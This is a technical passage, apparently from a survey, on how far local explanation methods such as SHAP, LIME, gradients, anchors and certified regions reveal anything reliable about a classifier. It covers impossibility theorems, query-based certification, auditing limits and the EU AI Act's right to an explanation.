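A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of one term per feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its own term were the whole score. A method can be linear even if the classifier is not. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, and their users often cite such properties as a reason to trust them.

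Suppose three banks score applicants on income alone, and every income from 0 to 100,000 is equally common. The table shows each bank's score at five incomes, and the score changes linearly between them.

| Bank | 0 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| B | −3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

An applicant on 50,000 scores 2 at each bank, and each bank's average score is 0, so any complete method must give income an attribution of 2 at all three. Yet a small raise would increase the applicant's score at bank A, reduce it at bank B and leave it unchanged at bank C. The attribution can also change without any change in the scores near 50,000. If bank A lowered its scores at the two extremes from −3 to −8 but kept those between 40,000 and 60,000 the same, the attribution would double to 4.

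Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with income near this applicant" and "the score falls", using only the attribution. The user's rule for choosing may involve chance. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis across all classifiers that fit it, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of switching to the second hypothesis across all classifiers that fit that one.

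Consider a rule that concludes "falls" with probability 0.7 whenever income's attribution is 2. It gives the right answer for bank B 70% of the time and for bank A 30% of the time. Any other rule faces the same trade-off, because it can't treat the two banks differently. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

In the theorems, "no better than random guessing" means that a user who doesn't know more about the classifier cannot guarantee better results from the attribution than from ignoring it and tossing a weighted coin. The theorems do not show how often the user would be right about the classifiers that companies actually build.

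The proof constructs pairs like banks A and B for any input. Given any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a classifier that has both, because its scores further away can be adjusted until the average produces that attribution. This requires background data with at least one training example outside the neighbourhood. The set of possible classifiers must also include functions made of a few linear pieces, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size.

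The theorem applies to three common uses of attributions. The simplest is checking whether a tiny change in a feature affects the score. The gradient is always right about this for small enough changes, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be wrong however small the change, because they also depend on scores far from the input.

People also use attributions to look for spurious features, which the classifier should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An attribution of zero doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials whose researchers made this kind of inference when they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

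The third use is recourse, or advising people how to get a better decision. A positive attribution for income doesn't mean that a higher income would help, as bank B shows. Earlier work proved that many attribution methods can fail at recourse for inputs near the boundary between two decisions, and the theorem extends this finding to every input.

### Experiments and direct queries

To see whether real networks behave better than the theorem requires, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three contained small images. For each network, they took 20 test inputs and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. This showed whether the output rose with the feature and whether it was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to predict both answers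 from the attributions.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others. On images, every method was close to random. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so a gradient stays accurate farther from the input.

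Part of SHAP's failure at recourse comes from the rule used to interpret the attributions, which predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever its attribution was above a threshold. This rule would fail even on the linear loan formula, where missed payments had an attribution of 3 but a slope of −3. A user who knew the average number of missed payments could correct for this. The experiment is good evidence against inferring recourse from the sign of a SHAP value, as some published work does, but weaker evidence that a careful user could extract nothing from SHAP values.

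The results for Integrated Gradients fit this account. The method generally did better when the reference input had every feature at its minimum instead of its average. For a linear score, a reference at the minimum always gives a feature's attribution the same sign as its slope, because the feature's value can't be lower than the reference.

The image experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, but people who look at a saliency map usually want to know about a region, such as the watermark. The experiment didn't test regions.

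Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the classifier on as many altered inputs as it takes. To check whether a classifier uses a feature, for example, the user changes the feature at random $n$ times and looks for a change in the output. This never produces a false alarm. If the feature does matter, the probability of finding out is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

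where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, $\delta$ is how far the feature may move, and $L$ is a cap on how fast the output can change. With $L = 1$, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a 0.01 change in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a watermark, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 queries.

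Direct queries answer the question only for this input and the chosen range of changes, and they require access to the classifier, which a refused applicant doesn't have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), like *Impossibility Theorems*, starts from the task and evaluates explanations by how much they help with a stated decision. It proves that explanations that are a fixed function of the features and the prediction add nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. On this view, such an explanation can only help people who wouldn't have worked out its implications for themselves.

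### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular question about the classifier, while Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about it, whatever the question. Günther and colleagues gave their answer in a September 2025 paper, which they have since retitled.

The analysis begins with a set of functions that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Learning the prediction for one input removes the functions that give that input a different score, and learning the explanation removes those that would have a different explanation. An explanation is non-trivial if it removes at least one function. It is informative if the functions that remain form a less complex set than before.

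Their measure of complexity, called Rademacher complexity, is how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Imagine drawing $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the data and tossing a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1. Then look for the function in the set whose scores best match the labels, and average the quality of that best match over many repetitions:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

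If scores lie between −1 and 1, a set with a single function has complexity 0, and a set that can match every sequence of coin tosses has complexity 1. With the latter set, the user cannot rule out any pattern of decisions on those $n$ inputs.

If a bank "explains" a loan refusal by repeating that it refused the loan, the explanation is perfectly faithful but adds no information about the classifier. Always highlighting the largest number on the application form adds none either, because that number doesn't depend on the classifier.

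Gradients are highly informative about linear scores, because the score and gradient at one input determine the whole function. This no longer holds if the score can deviate even slightly from a straight line. For example, $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its gradient ranges from −9 to 11. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative if the possible scores include every differentiable function that stays within a small distance of a straight line. A change confined to a tiny neighbourhood of the input can give any such function the required gradient while leaving its scores on the $n$ other inputs unchanged.

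They obtained similar results for other kinds of explanation. One kind, the counterfactual, is an altered input that gets a different decision, such as the same application with a higher income. A "weak" counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision, and a "strong" counterfactual is the one nearest to the original input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the classifier could be | Informative if |
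|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | — | The rule covers a positive share of cases |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or the score changes at a limited rate and the user knows its value at the counterfactual |
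| Strong counterfactual | — | Always, for the same large sets of functions |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, since SHAP uses scores from all over the input space. With the usual way of filling in absent features, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. When features are continuous, as income is, a randomly drawn person almost never shares an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the required SHAP values and still classify any finite list of other people in any way.

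This holds even for generalized additive models whose feature curves can be trees of any depth, because SHAP gives only one point on each curve.

Correlated features further limit what a SHAP explanation can reveal, because SHAP also uses the classifier's scores for combinations of feature values that never occur. A developer could change the SHAP values by altering those scores, without affecting any real decision.

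"Uninformative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. An anchor that is right for 95% of the people it covers gives a useful probability for the next person who meets its conditions, but on deep trees it still counts as uninformative because the exceptions could include any particular people. SHAP values also give information about an average, since subtracting their sum from an applicant's score always gives the average score, which is −2 in the loan example. The theorems therefore rule out conclusions about how the classifier treats particular other inputs, but not every statement about averages. Even a tiny reduction in complexity is enough for an explanation to count as informative.

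The conditions in the last column all limit how much the classifier can change between inputs. For gradients, the condition must limit the score's curvature (how quickly its slope changes) as well as the slope itself. In the family $f_t$ from the start of this section, the curvature is the size of $t$. If a developer guaranteed that the curvature was at most 0.5, the score at (−0.5, −0.8) could be no higher than −0.4, and the user would know that the answer there was "no".

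The developer can also add information to the explanation instead of changing the set of functions. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius and a limit on how fast explanations change within it. For functions with bounded slopes, a gradient is uninformative by itself but becomes informative with this guarantee. The guarantee has to be true, and certifying a region is a separate problem.

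### Whether trained classifiers are better behaved

One objection is that these are worst-case results. The three banks' scores are artificial, and a trained classifier is not an arbitrary differentiable function. If training tends to produce simple functions, explanations might be much more reliable in practice.

The problem also occurs on average, not only in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues considered scores of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable background data, a complete and linear attribution and the slope have opposite signs in a quarter to a half of draws. For example, if $n = 2$ and the background data has an average $x$ of 0 and an average $x^2$ of 0.6, the attribution is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. These scores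 are much simpler than a neural network, and drawing $a$ at random is not the same as training a model.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found that neither LIME nor Shapley values reliably detect the features that matter locally, even with independent features and exact calculations. Their alternative, R-LOCO, divides the inputs into regions where features have similar importance and explains each input using the region it falls in.

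Gradients provide better support for the objection. They succeeded on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tables, which suggests that certain trained networks are simple enough for a local explanation to work over a useful distance. Günther and colleagues also cite research on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature. Ordinary image classifiers often have noisy gradients that people can't interpret, while those trained to resist small changes to the image tend to have clearer ones. A developer may therefore be able to make explanations more informative without losing much accuracy.

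But a user can't tell from one explanation whether the classifier is well-behaved, so someone has to measure or guarantee that. We also don't know how low the curvature must be in practice, because Günther and colleagues prove only whether an explanation carries information, not how much. They note that even classifiers with limited curvature form quite a complex set. The objection is convincing for a particular classifier whose simplicity someone has checked, but not as a general reason to trust explanations of black boxes.

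Collecting more explanations helps only if the possible classifiers are simple enough. Günther and colleagues argue that explanations that are uninformative individually remain uninformative together, no matter how many there are. For simpler sets of classifiers, they expect that enough explanations would show whether a classifier uses a spurious or discriminatory feature, but they leave finding the required number to future work.

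### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide them, so someone refused credit would ask the bank, even if another company built the classifier.

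Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that this law postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates, which suggests that Article 86 already applies.

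However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, another law firm's guide, places the postponed rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. As of December 2026, an applicant might therefore formally have the right but be unable to use it for another year.

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanation methods in their current form would be appropriate under the Act. They argue that the recipient can't deduce anything tangible from an explanation unless the developer vouches for the classifier's simplicity or the explanation's local stability. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) had already made a legal, philosophical and technical case against relying on such methods when the parties' interests conflict,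 but Günther and colleagues' argument applies even if the bank is honest.

Günther and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to law. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, while the theorems concern what an explanation reveals about the classifier's other decisions. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that three missed payments lowered their score by 3 compared with the average applicant, and a court might accept that as meaningful. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that explanation methods themselves probe the classifier on other inputs, and that nobody can judge the quality of a method from each explanation in isolation.

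The argument is stronger if the applicant wants to contest the refusal or improve their chances next time. The attribution of −3 doesn't establish what would happen after a year without missed payments, or whether the bank treats similar applicants the same way. To establish either, the bank would have to supply more, such as a guarantee that the explanation holds for applicants within a stated range. Günther and colleagues leave open whether explanations with such additions would be good enough for high-risk decisions or whether regulators should abandon them.

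## Measuring how far around an input an explanation holds

A bank that wants to tell an applicant how far an explanation extends has to measure that range. In the two-feature example, the formula for the surrogate's error showed that errors stay within 0.04 as long as neither feature moves by more than 0.2. Nobody has such a formula for a real black box, so researchers run the classifier on other inputs and infer the range from its outputs. The weakest guarantee they look for is that the decision nearly always stays the same. Stronger guarantees require the surrogate to match the classifier's score, either over most of a region or at every point in it.

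### Rules that fix the decision

LIME's output doesn't show where its weights stop applying. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a neural network that rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight, so a reader might expect the word to make a positive rating more likely in other reviews too, but it doesn't in a review containing "not good".

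An anchor replaces the weights with an if-then rule. If "not" and "bad" both appear, the network almost always outputs "positive", whatever the other words are. If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and the reader knows that it provides no information. Every rule $A$ has a precision and a coverage:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[f(z) = f(x)\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[A \text{ applies to } z\bigr].$$

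Here $D$ is a distribution of altered copies of the input $x$, and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ is the same distribution restricted to copies that satisfy the rule. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. They look for the anchor with the highest coverage.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so their program builds rules up gradually:

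1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend it in every possible way by one condition that the original input meets.
3. Estimate the precision of each candidate by running the classifier on altered copies that satisfy it, with most of the runs going to candidates that could still turn out to be the best.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 2, dropping any whose coverage is below that of the best anchor so far.

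The program can always find an anchor, because a rule that lists every feature of the input is perfectly precise, but such a rule covers almost no other inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people by asking 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what classifiers would do on new cases. Two classifiers used tabular data, one to predict income and the other to predict reoffending. A third answered questions about two photographs. The students could reply "I don't know", and precision counts only the predictions they made. The table shows the results after they had seen one explanation.

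| Task | Precision with LIME | Precision with an anchor | Cases predicted with LIME | Cases predicted with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Reoffending | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First photograph | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second photograph | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Students with anchors also answered faster on all four tasks, but they made far fewer predictions. On the income task, students with LIME predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% incorrectly, while students with an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Anchors seem to help mainly by letting people know when not to guess. Their advantage in precision was also uneven. After a second explanation, LIME was slightly ahead on income (89.9% against 87.4%) and far behind on reoffending (72.9% against 95.8%).

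Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users on three tabular datasets to separate the content of the explanations from how people read them. Simulated users who applied LIME's weights to every test case were right 66–81% of the time, compared with 93–99.7% for anchors. The researchers then let the LIME users skip cases where the surrogate was unsure, and tuned the cut-off until both groups were equally precise. After this tuning, LIME covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. No real user could do this tuning, because it requires the classifier's outputs on the test cases. Still, LIME's weights evidently contain a good deal of information about other inputs, though people can't use it safely without knowing the range of inputs over which the weights hold.

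A typical anchor in the simulation covered between 1% and 29% of test cases. Coverage is lowest near the boundary between two decisions. The income classifier gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, occupation and country. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, even though it is unclear how far its explanations hold.

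Precision and coverage also depend on how the program makes the altered copies. For tables, it keeps the features named in the rule and takes the rest from another person's row, which can produce combinations no real person could have. For photographs, it keeps some patches and pastes a different picture over the rest. Such composites can be revealing, as when a classifier still predicted "beagle" for a beagle's head on a human body. But high coverage among composites doesn't imply high coverage among real photographs, where Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect it to be extremely small.

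### Boxes in which the surrogate stays close

An anchor doesn't show how the score changes among the inputs that satisfy its rule. To see that, a user needs the surrogate and a region where it is accurate. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, look for such a region in the form of a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. A user can check whether the explanation applies to another input by comparing each feature with its limits.

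A point in the box is faithful if the outputs of the classifier and the surrogate differ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ there. The purity of the box is the fraction of its volume that is faithful. Havasi and colleagues want the largest box around the input with a purity of at least 99%.

This guarantee covers the score, so the surrogate's gradient could still be wrong if the classifier has tiny ripples. But if the surrogate rises by more than $2\varepsilon$ between two faithful points, the classifier's score must rise too. In the two-feature example, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.04 and the surrogate's slope for $x_1$ is 0.8, this applies to any increase in $x_1$ of more than 0.1 between faithful points.

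Even that example has no single largest box. Each feature ranges from −1 to 1, so the possible inputs fill an area of 4. The square with $x_1$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.6 and 1 is completely faithful and has an area of 0.16, 4% of the total. The flatter box with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.72 and 0.88 is also completely faithful and has the same area, but the two share only 40% of their area.

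With more features, there can be a huge number of large boxes that barely overlap, and a program has to test each one separately. Havasi and colleagues turned this into a proof that finding the largest box is intractable. They consider a set of

$$K = \binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$$

possible classifiers with $D$ features, whose outputs are so similar that each query can rule out at most one of them. Each has a different largest box, so the program has to identify the right classifier, which takes $K/2$ queries on average. This is 126 queries for 10 features and about 78 million for 30. The result is for the worst case, but it means that no program can promise to come close to the largest box for every classifier.

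Their own program looks for a large box, though not necessarily the largest. It first varies each feature alone to find an interval where the surrogate is faithful, then merges the features into larger and larger groups, searching only within the limits found so far. At each merge it samples points, finds a large box that contains no unfaithful ones, and tests this box on fresh random points. If any of these is unfaithful, the program adds it to the sample and looks for another box.

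Merging is essential because changing features together can cause errors that changing each one alone does not. In the two-feature example, the surrogate is exact when only one feature changes, so the first stage would accept the full range of both. The error appears only when the program varies them together.

The final test is simple. If less than a share $\rho$ of the box is faithful, then $M$ random points will all be faithful with a probability below $\rho^M$. To keep this probability at or below $\delta$, the program needs

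$$M = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log \rho} \right\rceil$$

faithful points in a row. For 99% purity and 99% confidence, this is 459. A program that tests many boxes has more chances to be lucky, so Havasi and colleagues divide the permitted 1% among all the tests. The first test then needs about 510 points and the hundredth about 1,340.

They compared their method on random forests with two simpler ones. One grows a ball around the input, and the other greedily pushes out the sides of a small box. On breast cancer data with 30 features, their box for a linear surrogate had an average volume of $10^{20.9}$, against $10^{6.2}$ for the greedy box and $10^{4.6}$ for the ball. The differences are smaller per feature, with a typical width of about 5 standard deviations for their box, 1.6 for the greedy box and 1.4 for a box with the same volume as the ball.

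The test is strict because one unfaithful point is enough to fail a box. The boxes that passed were usually about 99.99% pure, but this strictness also makes them smaller. In an artificial problem with 30 features, where Havasi and colleagues could calculate the best answer, the largest 99% pure box was about five billion times bigger than the one their program found.

Havasi and colleagues also used the boxes to catch misleading explanations. They took surrogates that gave an important feature no weight and compared them with two classifiers, an honest one that ignored the feature and a dishonest one that used it. The boxes were much longer along that feature for the honest classifier. The inputs had been selected because the feature made a clear difference to the dishonest classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would catch a false claim about a randomly chosen person.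 One honest explanation also got a small box, because the program doesn't always find the largest one. A long box is therefore good evidence that the surrogate can safely leave the feature out over that range, but a short box is only a reason to investigate.

### Cubes without exceptions

A box that is 99% pure may still contain an applicant for whom the surrogate is badly wrong. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for a region where the fidelity never falls below a threshold in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. They define fidelity as one minus the gap between classifier and surrogate, so a tolerance of 0.04 means a threshold of 0.96. Their region is a cube centred on the input, so they only have to find its half-width, which is the distance each feature may move. The drawback is that the most sensitive feature limits how far all the others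 may move.

The Ecertify program queries the classifier at points inside a cube. If it finds no violation, it doubles the cube's half-width or goes halfway towards the smallest cube that has failed. If it finds one, it goes halfway back to the last cube that passed. After a fixed number of rounds, it reports the largest cube that passed.

In the two-feature example, the correct half-width is 0.2. Starting from 0.1, Ecertify would pass the squares with half-widths 0.1 and 0.2, and should then fail those with half-widths 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. At 0.25, the violations are in the four corners and fill 7.4% of the square. (The square extends slightly beyond the range of $x_2$, but the formula still gives a score outside that range.) If Ecertify sampled the whole square, 10 random queries would miss every violation 46% of the time, and 100 queries would miss them all about 0.04% of the time.

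Ecertify saves queries by skipping the inner square that has already passed. Violations fill 21% of the frame between half-widths 0.2 and 0.25, so 10 queries there miss them 10% of the time. If the outer half-width is 0.21 instead, violations fill 4.8% of the frame, and 10 queries miss them 61% of the time. A false pass would do little harm here, because the largest error in the square is 0.044.

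The guarantee from Dhurandhar and colleagues allows for such near misses. If the worst point in the cube falls short of the threshold by at least $\epsilon$, then $Q$ uniform queries fail to detect a violation with probability at most

$$e^{-Q\,F(f^* + \epsilon)},$$

where $f^*$ is the lowest fidelity in the cube and $F(f^* + \epsilon)$ is the probability that a random query lands on a point within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. Neither is known in advance, so the program estimates them from its samples. The guarantee is weakest when a serious violation is confined to a sliver of the cube, as can happen with decision trees, whose scores jump. "No exceptions" therefore means that the program found none and was unlikely to miss a sizeable one.

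Ecertify can choose its queries in three ways. The simplest is to spread them evenly. The second picks random centres and samples around each, using more centres and fewer samples per centre with each round. The third is adaptive: it repeatedly drops the half of the centres with the best fidelity and uses its remaining queries around the others, where a violation is more likely.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested these strategies on an artificial classifier with a known answer. Near the input, the classifier's score was the sum of $d$ features, and the surrogate's was three quarters of that sum. With a threshold of 0.75, the surrogate may be wrong by up to 0.25. The error is largest at the corners of the cube where all the features move in the same direction, and there it is $0.25\,d\,w$. This reaches 0.25 when $w = 1/d$, which is therefore the correct half-width.

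All three strategies came close to this with enough queries. With 10 features and 10,000 queries per cube, the average half-widths were 0.1, 0.117 and 0.1. With only 10 queries, the adaptive strategy returned 0.142, so it certified a cube where the explanation fails. A general-purpose optimiser that Dhurandhar and colleagues adapted for comparison returned 0.3. With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries, the optimiser took 289 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for uniform sampling and 5 for the adaptive strategy.

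They then tested the methods on real data, including two collections of photographs and HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records with 23 features. Uniform sampling was good enough for the tabular data, while the adaptive strategy worked best on the larger photographs, which have more than 40,000 dimensions. The methods usually converged to similar half-widths, though nobody knows the correct half-widths for these classifiers.

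LIME's cubes were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP usually matched the classifier exactly at the input but became inaccurate sooner, while LIME was less accurate at the input and remained adequate over a wider range. LIME's fidelity at the input was 0.87 for one HELOC applicant and below 0.75 for another, so LIME had no valid region for the second applicant, though SHAP did. The comparison covers five typical inputs per dataset and requires turning SHAP values into a surrogate, even though, as the loan example showed, a SHAP value isn't a slope.

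A certified region lets a company reuse an explanation instead of calculating a new one for each person. On HELOC, Dhurandhar and colleagues needed about a tenth as many LIME explanations to cover the dataset, and used 80% fewer queries. However, they counted a person as covered if the top 60% of features by LIME's ranking fell inside the cube. The certificate doesn't apply to people whose other features lie outside the cube, so the savings overstate the certified cubes' coverage. The researchers checked the fidelity for these people directly and found that it usually met the threshold.

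They also calculated new explanations for people inside and outside the cubes. The five most important features overlapped with those of the original explanation by an average of 85% inside and 77% outside. Explanations were therefore more similar to the original inside the cubes, but most of the top features were the same outside too.

If a developer can guarantee something about the classifier, part of the region needs no queries at all. Dhurandhar and colleagues show that when the score changes by at most $l$ per unit of distance, a linear surrogate with coefficients $\alpha$ that is exact at the input stays within the tolerance up to a distance of

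$$\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\lVert \alpha \rVert + l}.$$

In the two-feature example, this is 0.04 / (0.94 + 1.41) = 0.017, which guarantees a square with a half-width of only 0.012. A limit on curvature guarantees a much larger square. The curvature of $x_1x_2$ is at most 1, so the error is at most half the squared distance. The error therefore stays within 0.04 up to a distance of 0.283, and the largest square inside a circle of that radius has a half-width of exactly 0.2.

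### Auditors who see only decisions and explanations

In all these procedures, the tester chooses inputs and runs the classifier on them. A consumer group that collects letters from loan applicants can't do that. It has only real applications, with the bank's decision and an explanation for each.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked how many cases such an auditor needs. The auditor chooses the highest acceptable local loss $\gamma$ and wants to know what share of explanations have a higher loss. In their method, the auditor splits the cases into two groups. For each case in the first group, the auditor finds the cases from the second group that fall in its explanation's region, and counts how often the surrogate gets the bank's decision on them wrong.

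This works only if enough cases fall in each region. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\lambda$ is the smallest coverage of any explanation, $\varepsilon_1$ is the permitted relative error in $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the final share. When coverage is small, halving it doubles the number of cases. If the smallest coverage falls from 20% to one in 19,683, the limit from the three-spheres theorem for ten features, the second term grows by a factor of about 3,900.

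Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that any auditing method, on almost any continuous data, will fail at least a third of the time for some classifier and set of explanations unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. This is true even when each explanation is just a box with a single label, like an anchor.

The auditor can't tell how many explanations fail by pooling single test cases from many regions, and needs several cases from the same region. Suppose one bank's explanations are each wrong for 10% of the cases in their regions, while at another bank half the explanations are wrong for 20% and the rest are never wrong. With one test case per region, the auditor would see an error rate of 10% at both banks. But if the acceptable loss is 15%, all of the first bank's explanations pass and half of the second bank's fail.

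A tester who can choose the inputs avoids this obstacle. The test for guarantee regions needs 459 points whether the box covers a fifth of applicants or one in a billion, because the tester generates the points inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy, and that an independent auditor with more access is needed.

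### Volume, real cases and averages

Points spread evenly through a box may not resemble the real applicants in it. In the two-feature square with a half-width of 0.25, 7.4% of the area violates the tolerance. If the two features always rose and fell together by equal amounts, with every amount equally likely, the applicants would lie along a diagonal and 20% of them would violate the tolerance. If only one feature varied, none would. A purity of 99% therefore doesn't mean the explanation works for 99% of the applicants in the box.

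A large volume doesn't guarantee high coverage. Havasi and colleagues measured coverage on artificial data made up of five clusters. With ten features, their boxes for linear surrogates contained 53% of the input's own cluster on average, compared with 14% for greedy boxes and 0.5% for balls. With real data, a bank can count the past applicants in the box and check how often the surrogate was right about them. An applicant can interpret this coverage and loss more easily than a volume or a half-width.

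Testing the whole box still has an advantage. If the surrogate is accurate at every point in the box, it is accurate for any group of people who fall inside, including groups the bank has never served. A surrogate with a low loss among past applicants may be inaccurate for those new groups.

Requiring accuracy everywhere in the region can make the region tiny. In the artificial example with ten features, the central piece of the classifier extends from −2 to 2 in each feature, and the certified cube fills about one ten-trillionth of it. Yet the surrogate is within tolerance on about a fifth of that piece, because positive and negative features often cancel. The worst corner determines the size of the cube, even though few inputs are near a corner.

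Many papers on LIME report an average instead. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure fidelity with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces on altered copies of the input. For a neural network trained on California house prices, $R^2$ rose from 0.297 with a linear surrogate to 0.960 with their neural decision tree. But an average can hide local failures. In the two-feature square with a half-width of 0.25, the linear surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.98 despite the violations in the corners. An average is suitable for comparing surrogates, but an applicant who plans to act on an explanation needs to know about the exceptions.

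### Ranges with a proof

A tester who has the classifier's full formula doesn't need to sample. A logic-based or "abductive" explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For the applicant at the bank with the original linear formula, the explanation would be "income is 50,000 and missed payments are 1", since age can take any value without changing the decision.

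*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey from July 2026, describes anchors as approximations of minimal sets of features whose values guarantee a decision. According to the survey, a program can find a minimal set by trying to remove each feature in turn. At each step, a solver checks whether any permitted input with the remaining values would get a different decision. The number of checks grows linearly with the number of features, but each check can be slow for a complex classifier.

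A rule about exact values covers very few people, so *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each value with the widest set of values that preserves the guarantee. The loan rule could become "income is above 35,000 and missed payments are at most 1". Everyone who satisfies this rule gets the loan, and the guarantee has no sampling error. But it covers only the category, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out for explanations of this kind. The rule applies both to the original applicant, who scores 3, and to someone who earns 36,000 and barely passes with 0.2.

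Widening the range allowed for one feature can leave less room to widen the others. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) proposes two methods. Onestep uses a solver to push each limit as far as possible, one feature after another. Twostep first widens each range part of the way, then goes through the features again to use up the remaining room. For one iris flower, Onestep allowed sepal widths from 2.51 to 4.40 but left the upper limit for petal length at the flower's own value of 1.40. Twostep raised the lower limit for sepal width to 2.84, which allowed petal lengths up to 1.73. Twostep's rule covered 13 flowers, compared with 8 for Onestep's.

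Twostep increased average coverage by up to 72.6%. The table shows the results for small neural networks on seven of the 12 datasets. The count includes the case that the rule explains, so the minimum is 1.

| Dataset | Features | Cases | Covered by Onestep | Covered by Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 149.55 | 157.78 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.15 | 33.34 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.42 | 8.90 |
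| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

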